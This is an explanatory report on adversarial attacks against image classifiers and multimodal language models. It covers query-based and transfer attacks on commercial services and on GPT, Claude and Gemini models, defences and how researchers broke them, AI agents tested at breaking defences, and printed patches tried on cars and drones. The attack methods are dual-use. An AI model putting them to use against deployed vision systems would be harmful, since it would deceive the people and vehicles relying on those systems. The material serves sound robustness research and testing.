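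Targeted examples transfer less well. Liu and colleagues computed theirs on several substitute models at once, reasoning that a change that fools many models is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. Even so, only 18 percent of these examples worked against the company Clarifai's classifier. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of ten years of research, describes another use for substitutes. Some models, such as decision trees, have no gradient, so the adversary can compute one on a smooth copy of the model.

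Querying the target avoids reliance on transfer but can take many attempts. The plainest approach raises and lowers each pixel value in turn and watches the score. For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, that takes 536,406 queries for one gradient. Ilyas and colleagues changed all the pixels at once, in random patterns:

estimated gradient = 1 ÷ (2nσ) × sum of [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] × uᵢ

F is the score of the label the adversary wants, each uᵢ is one of n random patterns, and σ is a small number. For each pattern, the adversary compares the score when the pattern is added to the image with the score when it is subtracted. A pattern gets a positive weight in the sum if it raises the score and a negative weight if it lowers it. In IEEE Spectrum's *Hacked Dog Pics Can Play Tricks on Computer Vision AI*, Ilyas explained that the mathematics recovers each pixel's contribution from these grouped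 changes. The estimate then replaces the true gradient in projected gradient descent.

Many services return scores for only a few labels, and the one the adversary wants may not be among them. In that case, the attack starts from a picture that already has that label. To get a photograph of skiers labelled "dog", the program starts with a photograph of a dog and changes it step by step to look like the photograph of skiers, while keeping "dog" among the returned labels.

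If the service returns no scores, the adversary can approximate a score by adding random noise to the image many times and counting how often the classifier still returns the wanted label. An image well inside the "dog" region keeps its label under noise more often than one near the edge, so the share of noisy copies that keep the label rises and falls much as a score would.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the three settings on an ImageNet classifier with randomly chosen target labels and ε = 0.05. They used 1,000 images for the first two rows and 100 for the last.

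| What the adversary sees | Success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

At the time, Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500. At that price, a typical attack would have cost about $22 with full scores. Attacks still worked when the classifier returned only labels, without scores, but a typical one would have cost about $6,500.

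Later methods need far fewer queries. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) describes one that picks a random direction from a fixed set, tries adding it to the image or subtracting it, and checks how the classifier's score changes. The program takes fewer than 20 lines of code, and the researchers used it to attack Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labeling service.

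The attack in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) combines queries to the target with 20 substitute models. On 100 images that Google's service had labelled correctly, the attack changed the top label in 91 percent of cases, using an average of 2.9 queries per image and a perturbation budget of 12/255. Any new top label counted as a success, but Google's labels overlap (one picture can be both "dog" and "dog like mammal"), so some changes may have been harmless.

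### The rifles and the helicopter

The best-known attack on Google Cloud Vision appeared in December 2017 in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the 2018 paper. The attack started with a photograph that the service labelled "weapon" and "firearm", among other terms. The program lowered the highest score of any label that meant something like "gun", so that a switch from one word for a gun to another would not count. The original label disappeared from the results. Morris (2017), in *How Google AI Was Tricked Into Thinking This Photo of Machine Guns Was a Helicopter*, reported that the service now classified the picture as probably a helicopter.

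The attack was untargeted, so the label "helicopter" was not chosen in advance. The paper doesn't report how many queries this picture took. Its averages of 4,910 queries for CIFAR-10 and 24,780 for ImageNet come from targeted attacks on other classifiers with half the perturbation limit, so neither can be used as the figure for this picture. The limit for the rifles was 0.1, which allows each pixel value to change by up to 25 out of 255, about three times the common limit of 8/255.

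In the targeted attack on the skiers, also with a budget of 0.1, the service scored the altered image 91 percent for "dog" and 84 percent for "snow". *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017), a post by LabSix, the student group behind the work, offered the original and altered images for download so anyone could test them on Google's public demonstration. The rifle and skier examples show that the attack could work on a commercial product, but a success rate can't be estimated from two chosen pictures.

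In *Adversarial Machine Learning Poses a New Threat to National Security*, written for AFCEA, a US military communications association, Alhajjar said that a weapon system trained to respond to machine guns might stay passive if it took them for a helicopter, or might mistake a helicopter for a machine gun. Morris was more cautious, pointing out that the attack relied on digitally altering a flat image, and that a self-driving car works with richer data that is harder to manipulate. Logan Engstrom, one of the students, told IEEE Spectrum at the time that there had been no notable incidents yet.

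### Models that read both images and text

Multimodal large language models, which companies now sell, take a picture and a written request and reply in sentences. They have no fixed list of labels, so experimenters define a successful attack differently. The experimenters pick a source picture, such as a dog, and a target picture, such as a pair of scissors, then alter the source slightly to try to make the model describe the target. Another language model usually compares the reply with a description of the target picture and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. A score above a cut-off, often just 0.3, counts as a success.

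The attacks rely on transfer, meaning that an image altered to fool one model can also fool another. Researchers use openly available networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, and alter the source image until its numbers resemble those of the target image. They then submit the altered image to the commercial model.

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) claims in its full title a success rate of over 90 percent against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. In one comparison of substitute models, the success rate was 85 percent against GPT-4o and 76 percent against Google's Gemini 2.0. By the strictest of the comparison's three keyword measures, the rates were 14 and 5 percent. The attacked models often picked up the target's general theme but missed most of its details.

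The cut-off matters just as much for newer models. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested its attack on a benchmark of 1,000 picture pairs, using the request "Describe this image." With the cut-off at 0.9, the attack succeeded on 3.8 percent of pairs for GPT-5.4, 12.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.0 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. For versions of these models that reason at length before answering, the rates were 3.3, 15.0 and 4.6 percent, so the reasoning gave little protection.

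Newer models are not reliably harder to fool. The attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) succeeded 69.2 percent of the time on Claude 4.6 and 76.5 percent on Claude 4.7. The most recent large test, in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), used 1,000 picture pairs for each of five models: Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and three versions of GPT-5.6. The new attack succeeded 66.7 percent of the time on average, compared with 45.2 percent for the best earlier method. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the new attack succeeded 55.7 percent of the time and the better of two earlier attacks 25.0 percent, so tests that used only the earlier attacks would have made Luna look much safer than it was.

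The improvement may be partly because attackers now match more of the substitute model's internal workings. According to *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), earlier attacks used only the substitute's final layer, which tied the altered image too closely to that one model. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) addresses a different limit, the need to compute a new change for every picture. It describes itself as the first study of universal targeted attacks on closed commercial models, in which one pattern works on many images.

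Most of these figures come from automated tests, but *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) also shows the effect in replies from GPT, Gemini and Claude models through their ordinary browser interfaces. All three described a picture of a panda as a dog and a picture of a pizza in terms of elephants. When the target was a picture of a bird and scissors, the replies only drifted towards metallic or scissor-like features. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often the attack works.

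### From a file to a camera

A digital attack measures worst-case error, the share of images for which some change within the budget produces a wrong answer. A successful attack proves that the classifier can fail on that image, because anyone with the file and the model can repeat the error. The measured rate is a minimum, which a better attack may raise, as it did for Luna. The rate applies only to the model, images and budget tested, and it does not show how often the same model errs when nobody is trying to deceive it.

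An experiment on digital images cannot establish whether an attacker could make a camera record the altered pixel values. Outside the laboratory, an attacker can change only physical objects, unless they can break into the video feed.

In 2017, Ilyas and colleagues measured how many more queries an attack needs if it must also work when the camera is tilted. They made ten adversarial images meant to keep working when rotated by up to 30 degrees in either direction. On average, the classifier gave 95.7 percent of the rotated copies the label the attackers had chosen. Each image took an average of 3.78 million queries, about 150 times as many as their ordinary ImageNet attack, even though the perturbation budget was twice as large. The researchers rotated the images in software and did not test whether they would still work after being printed or photographed.

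## Laboratory experiments on defences and how they were broken

An attack on a digital image uses nearly the same calculation as training, so a developer can run attacks during training to teach the network to resist them. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in 2014 with their one-step attack. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues used a stronger attack with several steps and stated exactly what the training should achieve. Their method has held up under later testing, while many rival defences that initially reported better results failed almost completely.

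### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on unaltered pictures. Adversarial training lowers the average loss after the adversary has made the most damaging permitted change to each picture:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x is a training picture, y is its correct label and δ is any change to the picture within the perturbation budget ε. The adversary chooses δ to solve the maximisation inside the brackets, and the developer chooses θ to solve the minimisation outside them.

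Suppose network A gives a photograph of a bus a 90 percent probability of being a bus, but only 5 percent after the worst permitted change. Network B gives it 75 percent, and 60 percent after the worst change. Ordinary training favours A because it minimises the loss on the unaltered photograph, which is 0.11 for A and 0.29 for B. Adversarial training minimises the worst-case loss, so it favours B, whose loss is 0.51 compared with 3.00 for A.

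For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. For each training picture, the program starts from a random permitted change and takes seven steps of projected gradient descent, each of size 2. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture with its correct label. When the same picture comes up again, the program computes a new attack because the weights have changed.

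The attack takes seven gradient calculations, and adjusting the weights takes one more. Ordinary training needs only the one for the weights, so this version of adversarial training needs roughly eight times as much computation. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the computation needed grows with the number of attack steps.

Each adjustment uses only one altered copy of a picture, although the adversary could have chosen many others. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, which implies that the slopes at the worst change also show how to lower the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes smooth functions and an exact maximum. Neural networks do not provide these, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily in the experiments.

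The attack's seven steps might also miss a much more damaging change to an image. To check, the researchers restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, so they inferred that other attacks using only gradients would do little better. The experiment supports that inference but does not prove that any image is safe from a stronger attack.

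The table gives the resulting network's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The same design reached 95.2 percent on unaltered pictures after ordinary training.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 87.3% |
| One-step attack | 56.1% |
| Projected gradient descent, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| 7-step attack computed on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| 7-step attack computed on an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |

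The defence lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures by about 8 percentage points, and a white-box adversary still succeeds more than half the time. An adversary who has only an ordinary copy of the network achieves almost nothing.

Networks trained against one-step attacks with a large budget learned the peculiarities of those attacks and did not resist projected gradient descent at all. Small networks trained against projected gradient descent itself sometimes gave every picture the same label. Mądry and colleagues concluded that a robust network needs far more capacity than an ordinary one.

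Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change the network was trained on. Mądry and colleagues found that their handwritten-digit network, trained on L-infinity changes, resisted L2 changes well too. But *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* cites later research showing that such training mostly fails to protect against other types of attack.

### Defences that hide the slopes

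Projected gradient descent relies on useful gradients to find adversarial examples. Some defences remove those gradients but leave the adversarial examples in place, which researchers call gradient masking. The standard attack then fails, so the defence looks stronger than it is.

Suppose a filter rounds every pixel value to the nearest 10 before classification. The classifier scores "bus" 1.6 higher than "truck", and this gap shrinks by 0.2 for each unit added to one pixel's rounded value. That pixel is at 102, so the classifier receives 100. If the pixel is raised to 103, the classifier still receives 100 and the gap stays the same. The slope is therefore zero, so a gradient attack doesn't change the pixel.

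Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found a simple way round such filters in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Their program applies the filter as usual when it computes the label, but calculates the slopes as if the filter had left the image unchanged. The approximation is good because a filter that altered images heavily would also ruin the classifier's accuracy. In the example, the adversary now obtains a slope of −0.2 and raises the pixel by the full budget of 4, to 106. The filter rounds this up to 110, more than doubling the adversary's change, so the lead falls by 2 to −0.4 and the label changes to "truck".

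Other defences make the slopes random, for instance by randomly resizing each picture. The adversary averages the slopes over many random draws and uses the average to carry out the attack. Others rebuild the picture through a long series of calculations that makes the slopes shrink to nothing or grow out of control. Against these, the adversary searches over a different set of variables, chosen so that the rebuilding step does not change the resulting picture.

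Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks, but none had a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these seven completely and the other partly, under the threat model set in each paper.

| What the defence does | Test images | Accuracy under the new attack |
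|---|---|---|
| Encodes each pixel value as a row of on/off digits | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Crops, compresses or smooths the picture | ImageNet | 0% |
| Resizes and pads the picture at random | ImageNet | 0% |
| Switches off neurons at random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Flags pictures with unusual internal activity | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Moves the picture towards ones a generative model finds likely | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
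| Replaces the picture with the nearest one a generative model can produce | Handwritten digits | 55% |

Some of the designers had combined their defence with adversarial training, but the figures here are for the defence alone. The other two of the nine defences were forms of adversarial training and did not mask gradients. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47 percent accuracy. The other kept only 15 percent against attacks with half the perturbation budget, so a defence can be weak even if it does not mask gradients.

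Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking:

- One-step attacks work better than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks work better than white-box ones.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Each is a sign that the attack is malfunctioning. With no limit on how much an image can be changed, for instance, an adversary could turn any picture uniformly grey, so a working attack has to succeed every time. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, but many researchers treated it as a complete test and declared a defence sound if it showed none of the signs. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that defences which add random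 noise inside the network can pass even though their apparent robustness comes from gradient masking.

### Filters and detectors of altered inputs

Four of the defeated defences in the table filter the picture before classification. This approach is popular because a deployer can add a filter to an existing classifier without retraining it. It fails against an adversary who knows about the filter, because the adversary can attack the filter and classifier together as one longer classifier.

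A detector of adversarial inputs leaves the image unchanged and tries to recognise tampering, so that the system can refuse to answer or call a person. But the detector usually has gradients too, which an attacker can use to search for a change that reduces both the correct label's lead over the others and the detector's suspicion score. In the 2017 paper *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected: Bypassing Ten Detection Methods*, Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten methods they tested by writing a new loss function for the attack. He, Wei and colleagues found in the same year that combining several weak defences did not produce a strong one.

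Filters and detectors can still stop an attacker who doesn't know about them, which may be true of many real attackers. But a detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine pictures raises about six false alarms a minute on a camera that takes ten pictures a second.

### Testing with knowledge of the defence

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. By 2020 most researchers who proposed a defence tested it with such attacks, but often did so badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defences from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They circumvented all thirteen, even though the designers had attempted adaptive evaluations. Some strategies worked on several defences, but no single strategy would have been enough for all of them. The researchers concluded that adaptive attacks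 cannot be automated, because each one needs careful tuning to its target.

A success rate against standard attacks is weak evidence for a new defence. Its builders also have little incentive to break it. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker has to find only one way through, while a defender has to show that there is none. In practice, a defence earns some trust when skilled outsiders have attacked it with full knowledge of its design and failed. Buyers of a vision system can ask its maker whether this has happened.

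### AutoAttack and the RobustBench ranking

Attacks designed by experts take time, and results from different experts are hard to compare. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their step sizes automatically. The third searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and the fourth tries random squares of colour without using gradients. A picture counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool.

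Testing a classifier with four attacks instead of one can noticeably lower its measured accuracy. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested robust classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. One classifier kept 48.4 percent accuracy under 100 steps of projected gradient descent, but 42.4 percent under AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. Another classifier's accuracy fell from 55.1 to 50.1 percent in the same comparison.

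*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public ranking that uses AutoAttack. According to the RobustBench website, the organisers decided that adaptive evaluations are too slow and cannot be standardised, so they instead exclude types of model known to defeat standard attacks, such as classifiers with zero gradients or random behaviour. They also invite outsiders to submit better attacks and publish the lowest accuracy anyone has achieved against each model. The table gives entries from the CIFAR-10 ranking in April 2026, with a budget of 8/255.

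| Model | Accuracy without attack | Under AutoAttack | Under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2017 method | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Leader in October 2020 | 91.10% | 65.88% | 65.87% |
| Leader in April 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| Second place in April 2026 (MeanSparse) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

The 2017 method's accuracy has fallen by less than 2 points from the 45.8 percent its designers measured, an unusually small drop in this field. Two other defences published at good conferences are near the bottom of the list, with accuracies of 0.28 and 0.26 percent.

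MeanSparse would rank first if only AutoAttack counted. It adds an operation to an adversarially trained network to suppress small variations in the network's internal signals. An adaptive attack that replaces an awkward step with a simpler one when computing slopes cut its score by more than 2 points. The RobustBench ranking shows the same reversal on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, where MeanSparse falls from 44.78 to 42.25 percent, just behind a model at 42.66.

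Other corrections in the RobustBench list are larger. A 2021 defence built on differential equations scored 71.28 percent under AutoAttack, but adversarial examples generated from its underlying network reduced this to 64.20 percent, which is the second warning sign of masking. A defence that keeps only the most active neurons in each layer fell from 18.50 to 7.40 percent when testers ran one of AutoAttack's components 30 times. An adaptive attack reduced another model with the same defence to 0.16 percent. AutoAttack is thus a good minimum test. A bad score on it is conclusive, but other attacks may still lower a good one.

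*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that another MeanSparse model has the highest AutoAttack score on ImageNet, where the usual budget is only 4/255. Its accuracy is 62.12 percent under attack and 78.80 percent without. An adaptive attack may well lower the first figure, given what happened to MeanSparse on the two CIFAR sets.

Bunzel mainly studies the loss of accuracy in robust models. He compared 186 models from RobustBench with ordinary ones, because papers on robustness seldom report that comparison. On ImageNet, robust models were on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same design. On CIFAR-10, the gap was 7.9 points for the 41 models with an exact match. The best ordinary ImageNet classifier reaches 91.0 percent, 12.2 points above the most robust one, though part of that gap comes from differences in design. A deployer who faces no adversary but chooses the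 robust model accepts more everyday errors for protection it may never need.

### Whether more data and computation would be enough

Much of the progress since 2017 came from larger networks and more training pictures, many of them synthetic, meaning generated by other models. One training method in the CIFAR-10 ranking scores 67.73 percent with 20 million synthetic pictures and 57.09 percent without them, even in a slightly deeper network. The gains shrink as the number of pictures grows further. A 2023 model trained with 50 million synthetic pictures scores 70.69 percent, and the current leader, a larger network trained with 300 million, is only 3 points better.

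The current leading defence comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024), which measured how robustness grows with computation, data and the quality of synthetic pictures. The researchers used the resulting formulas to match the previous best model with 20 percent less computation. They also used them to estimate that matching human performance on CIFAR-10 would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time, even with unlimited data.

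In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people CIFAR-10 pictures that AutoAttack had altered. People scored about 90 percent, because the original label no longer fitted what they saw in roughly one picture in ten. The pictures measure only 32 by 32 pixels, so a budget of 8/255 can occasionally change what a blurred animal looks like. To score 100 percent, a classifier would have to disagree with people about the pictures whose labels no longer fitted.

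The leader's 73.71 percent is therefore about 16 points short of a realistic target and 26 points short of 100 percent. The estimate of 10³⁰ operations extrapolates far beyond any experiment and assumes current training methods, so a better method could change it. None had reached the top of the ranking by April 2026, almost two years later, and Bunzel notes that the newest model in RobustBench dates from 2024. This may be partly because researchers have moved on to other problems.

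### AI agents that break defences

If breaking each new defence takes an expert weeks, a weak defence can go unbroken because no expert has spent the time on it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can break defences. They gave an AI agent the code of published defences and asked it to produce adversarial examples without human help. They also included simplified defences like those a student might get as homework.

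Their agent broke 75 percent of the exercises but only 13 percent of the real defences. A stronger language model broke more of the real defences (21 percent) but fewer of the exercises (54 percent). Success on tidy exercises therefore poorly predicts success on the code that researchers publish, which is much harder to work with.

These results qualify the conclusion of Tramèr and colleagues that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. In early 2025, agents could already defeat a minority of real defences by themselves. Language models have become much better programmers since, so the figures are too old to estimate what current agents could do. The trend matters more to deployers than the figures, because a defence that is safe only while no expert tries to break it loses that protection once the expertise is easy to obtain.

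### Defences against patches

An adversarial patch can change the pixels in a small area by any amount, so neither adversarial training with a small ε nor a smoothing certificate covers it. Early patch defences looked for suspicious regions and blurred or removed them. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang et al., 2020) showed that simple white-box attacks broke most of these defences. An adversary who knows which features a defence looks for can design a patch without those features.

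*PatchCleanser*, by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), covers part of the picture with a blank mask, classifies the rest, and repeats this with the mask in different positions. The mask is large enough, and the positions close enough together, that at least one position hides the whole patch wherever it is, so the method does not need to recognise the patch.

If the classifier gives the same label for every mask position, the program returns that label. If the labels differ, the program keeps the mask at each position that gave a minority label and tries a second mask at every position. If all the results with the second mask match the minority label, the program returns it. If no minority label passes this test, the program returns the majority label.

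The guarantee holds for a picture if the classifier gives the correct label under every pair of masks. With 36 mask positions, there are 630 pairs to check. If an added patch produces a wrong minority label in the first round, one of the masks in the second round hides the patch completely. The classifier then gives the correct label because only genuine pixels remain, and the wrong label fails the test. If the correct label is in the minority, the mask that hides the patch leads to unanimous correct answers in the second round, so the correct label passes. No patch of the stated size can change the result, whatever its pattern and however much the adversary knows.

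PatchCleanser labelled 83.9 percent of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly, so it loses little accuracy on them compared with adversarial training. It certified 62.1 percent of pictures against a square patch covering 2 percent of the picture, or about 32 by 32 pixels in a 224 by 224 picture.

The defender must assume a maximum patch size in advance. The basic guarantee covers a single patch, not several patches or a fully painted vehicle. The classifier must run at least 36 times per picture, which is a burden on a small drone. The object must also be large enough to recognise with two pieces masked. A vehicle seen from high altitude may fill only a few dozen pixels, and a single mask could hide it entirely. The method protects classifiers, while surveillance systems normally use detectors. *ObjectSeeker*, a later paper from the same group, applies masking to detectors, and its guarantee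 covers patches meant to make an object disappear.

### What the GARD programme produced

In 2019, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). Its aim was to develop defences against broad classes of attack, because existing ones typically dealt with a single attack and failed against the next. The programme also funded theoretical work on why models are vulnerable.

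DARPA's public release at the end of 2021 consisted mostly of testing tools. Armory, a testbed from the company Two Six Technologies, runs attacks and defences repeatedly under the same conditions. IBM had started the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of ready-made attacks and defences, before GARD and developed it further under the programme. Google researchers contributed teaching material on how to evaluate a defence properly. In 2024 DARPA began transferring GARD's results to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, and its later SABER programme deals with testing AI systems for the battlefield.

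These tools address the failure that Athalye and colleagues found in 2018, which was that designers had not tested their own defences rigorously enough. They don't provide the general defence that GARD's name implied. The programme's other public product was APRICOT, a dataset in which the research organisation MITRE collected more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places. Developers can use it to test detectors on patches photographed with ordinary variation in distance, angle and light.

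## Physical tests with printed patterns, objects and products on sale

Once an adversary prints a pattern, the pixel values that reach the model also depend on the printer, the light, the viewpoint and the camera. These effects stopped many early adversarial examples from working. Researchers with full access to a model then accounted for these effects when computing the pattern, and fooled the model from a wide range of angles. In tests on products on sale, published attacks mostly failed against four recent cars, but one printed umbrella deceived three consumer drones.

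### What a pattern has to survive

Distance removes detail. An object of width s at distance d covers about

pixels = f × s ÷ d

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a road sign 75 centimetres wide covers 150 pixels at 5 metres and 15 pixels at 50 metres. A detail 2 centimetres wide in a pattern on the sign covers 4 pixels at the shorter distance. At the longer one it covers less than half a pixel and blends into its surroundings. The problem is worse for patches seen from the air.

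A flat pattern seen from 60 degrees to one side looks half as wide. Sun and shade change its brightness. Printers cannot reproduce every colour a screen can show, and their colours vary from one print to the next. The camera then adds noise and adjusts brightness and colour before the model receives the picture.

Kurakin and others showed in 2016 that some adversarial images still worked after being printed and photographed with a phone. Their set-up made this easier, because they photographed the page almost straight on and used software to straighten the photograph and crop it to the original square, using printed guide marks. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) cites two other studies, from 2016 and 2017, in which minor changes to an adversarial image often stopped it from working.

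Sharif and others (2016) printed eyeglass frames with a pattern that made a face-recognition system identify the wearer as someone else chosen in advance. They searched for one pattern that worked on a whole set of photographs, so small differences between the photographs mattered less. They also used a colour map to correct for the printer's limited and inaccurate colours. Athalye and colleagues point out that the method covered only head-on portraits.

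### Optimising over many views

Athalye and colleagues all belonged to LabSix, the student group that had attacked Google Cloud Vision. They replaced the fixed set of photographs with a large range of simulated views. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for the pattern with the best average result across those views:

maximise over x_adv: average over t of [ ln p(y* | t(x_adv)) − λ × d(t(x_adv), t(x)) ]

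Each t is one simulated view, such as a rotation combined with dimmer light. The first term is the log of the probability the model assigns to the chosen label y* in that view. The second term subtracts a penalty, weighted by λ, for the visible difference d between the altered object and the original.

Suppose an adversary wants the label "rifle" and has two candidate patterns, equally visible. The model gives "rifle" these probabilities from three directions:

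| View | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 99% | 60% |
| From the left | 99% | 60% |
| From above | 5% | 60% |
| Average probability | 68% | 60% |
| Average logarithm | −1.01 | −0.51 |

An ordinary attack optimised for only the head-on view would select pattern A. Expectation over transformation selects pattern B, because the logarithm heavily penalises a view in which the pattern almost completely fails. The classifier labels B "rifle" from all three directions, but A from only two.

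A program cannot check every view, so it draws a random batch at each step and follows the average slope. For solid objects, Athalye and colleagues used 40 views per step and reused most of them in the next step, because rendering is slow. Each pixel in a rendered view is a weighted sum of pixels in the object's surface texture, plus a constant, so the program can calculate slopes for the texture by working back from the model's output through the rendering.

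The method gives no assurance about views outside the simulated range. A wider range also usually requires a more visible change.

### The printed turtle

For printed objects, the simulation covered any rotation, brightness from half to double the normal level, camera noise, and colour errors of up to about 30 percent in each channel. Camera distance varied by only a fifth, from 2.5 to 3.0. The researchers had full access to the target, a standard ImageNet classifier called Inception v3, and chose at random which wrong labels it should assign.

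| What they tested | Views of each example | Chosen wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images, simulated | 1,000 | 96.4% | 0.9% |
| 200 solid objects, simulated | 100 | 83.4% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle, target "rifle" | 100 photographs | 82% | 2% |
| Printed baseball, target "espresso" | 100 photographs | 59% | 10% |

The classifier labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. The altered turtle succeeded about as often in photographs as the average simulated object, so the rough simulation was good enough in that case. The altered baseball succeeded much less often, and two objects are too few to estimate how well printing works in general. The photographers also chose their viewpoints by walking around the objects, so the percentages do not come from a random sample of views.

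Most photographs that missed the chosen label still got a wrong one, often one related to it. After "rifle", the most common labels for the turtle were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle". The table lists these as failures of the targeted attack, but a guard who relied on the software would still receive a false report of a weapon or a related object.

### Patches, stickers and people

The turtle disguises one object as another, and the earlier glasses were designed for one wearer's face. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues wanted a sticker that would work beside any object. They inserted a patch into random photographs at random positions, sizes and angles, and adjusted it to maximise the average log probability of the label "toaster", so the pattern had to work against many backgrounds as well as in many views. They believe it succeeds because a classifier has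 to return a single label and so learns to pick out the most striking item in a picture.

"Adversarial Patch" measured the attack digitally, by inserting a patch of each size into 400 test images and recording how often the classifier returned the chosen label. One version of the patch was computed on four models and tested on a fifth that had not been used to compute it. The computed patches worked far better than a picture of a real toaster, but they had to cover much more of the image than attacks designed for a single known picture.

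Brown and colleagues placed a printed patch on a table next to a banana. The VGG16 classifier's answer changed from "banana" with 97 percent confidence to "toaster" with 99 percent. This demonstrates that the attack can work but doesn't give a success rate. They also tested another developer's image-recognition app, which the patch fooled only when it filled a significant part of the picture. They expected a detector to find a "toaster" at the patch and still label the other objects correctly.

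Eykholt and others (2018) made a classifier read a stop sign as a different, chosen sign by putting black and white stickers on it. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) describes the attack as having high success rates in laboratory and field tests. The method optimises over photographs of the real sign, which reduces the need for simulation but requires many pictures of each new object. The attack also targeted a classifier, whereas the software in a car has to find the sign in a street scene first.

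Thys and others (2019) made a patch that hid people from a detector. People are harder to hide than stop signs in one respect. Stop signs all look nearly the same, but people differ in clothing, build and posture, so one patch has to work with very different surroundings.

### Road-sign attacks on four cars

Many cars now use a camera to read road signs and display them to the driver. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published ways of hiding a sign on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They borrowed or rented the cars and had no access to the software. They name five models (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but do not disclose which four of these they tested or which results belong to which car.

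The researchers chose three attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests: SIB, FTE and RP2, a version of the stop-sign sticker method aimed at detectors. They computed each attack on two open detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and tried the printed results on a stop sign and a 25 mph speed-limit sign. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits. This gave 30 combinations of attack, open detector, sign and car, and the researchers tested each in three drives.

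| Attack | Success reported on the model it was computed for | Success reported on other academic models | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 63.5% | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 60.5% | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 98.8% | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Two of the 30 combinations worked, or 6.7 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent when the original researchers tried their attacks on other academic models. Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs, so the 6.7 percent average understates how vulnerable that car's stop-sign recognition was to those two patterns. The car still read the speed-limit sign correctly under every attack. Wang and colleagues reported the weakness to the manufacturer.

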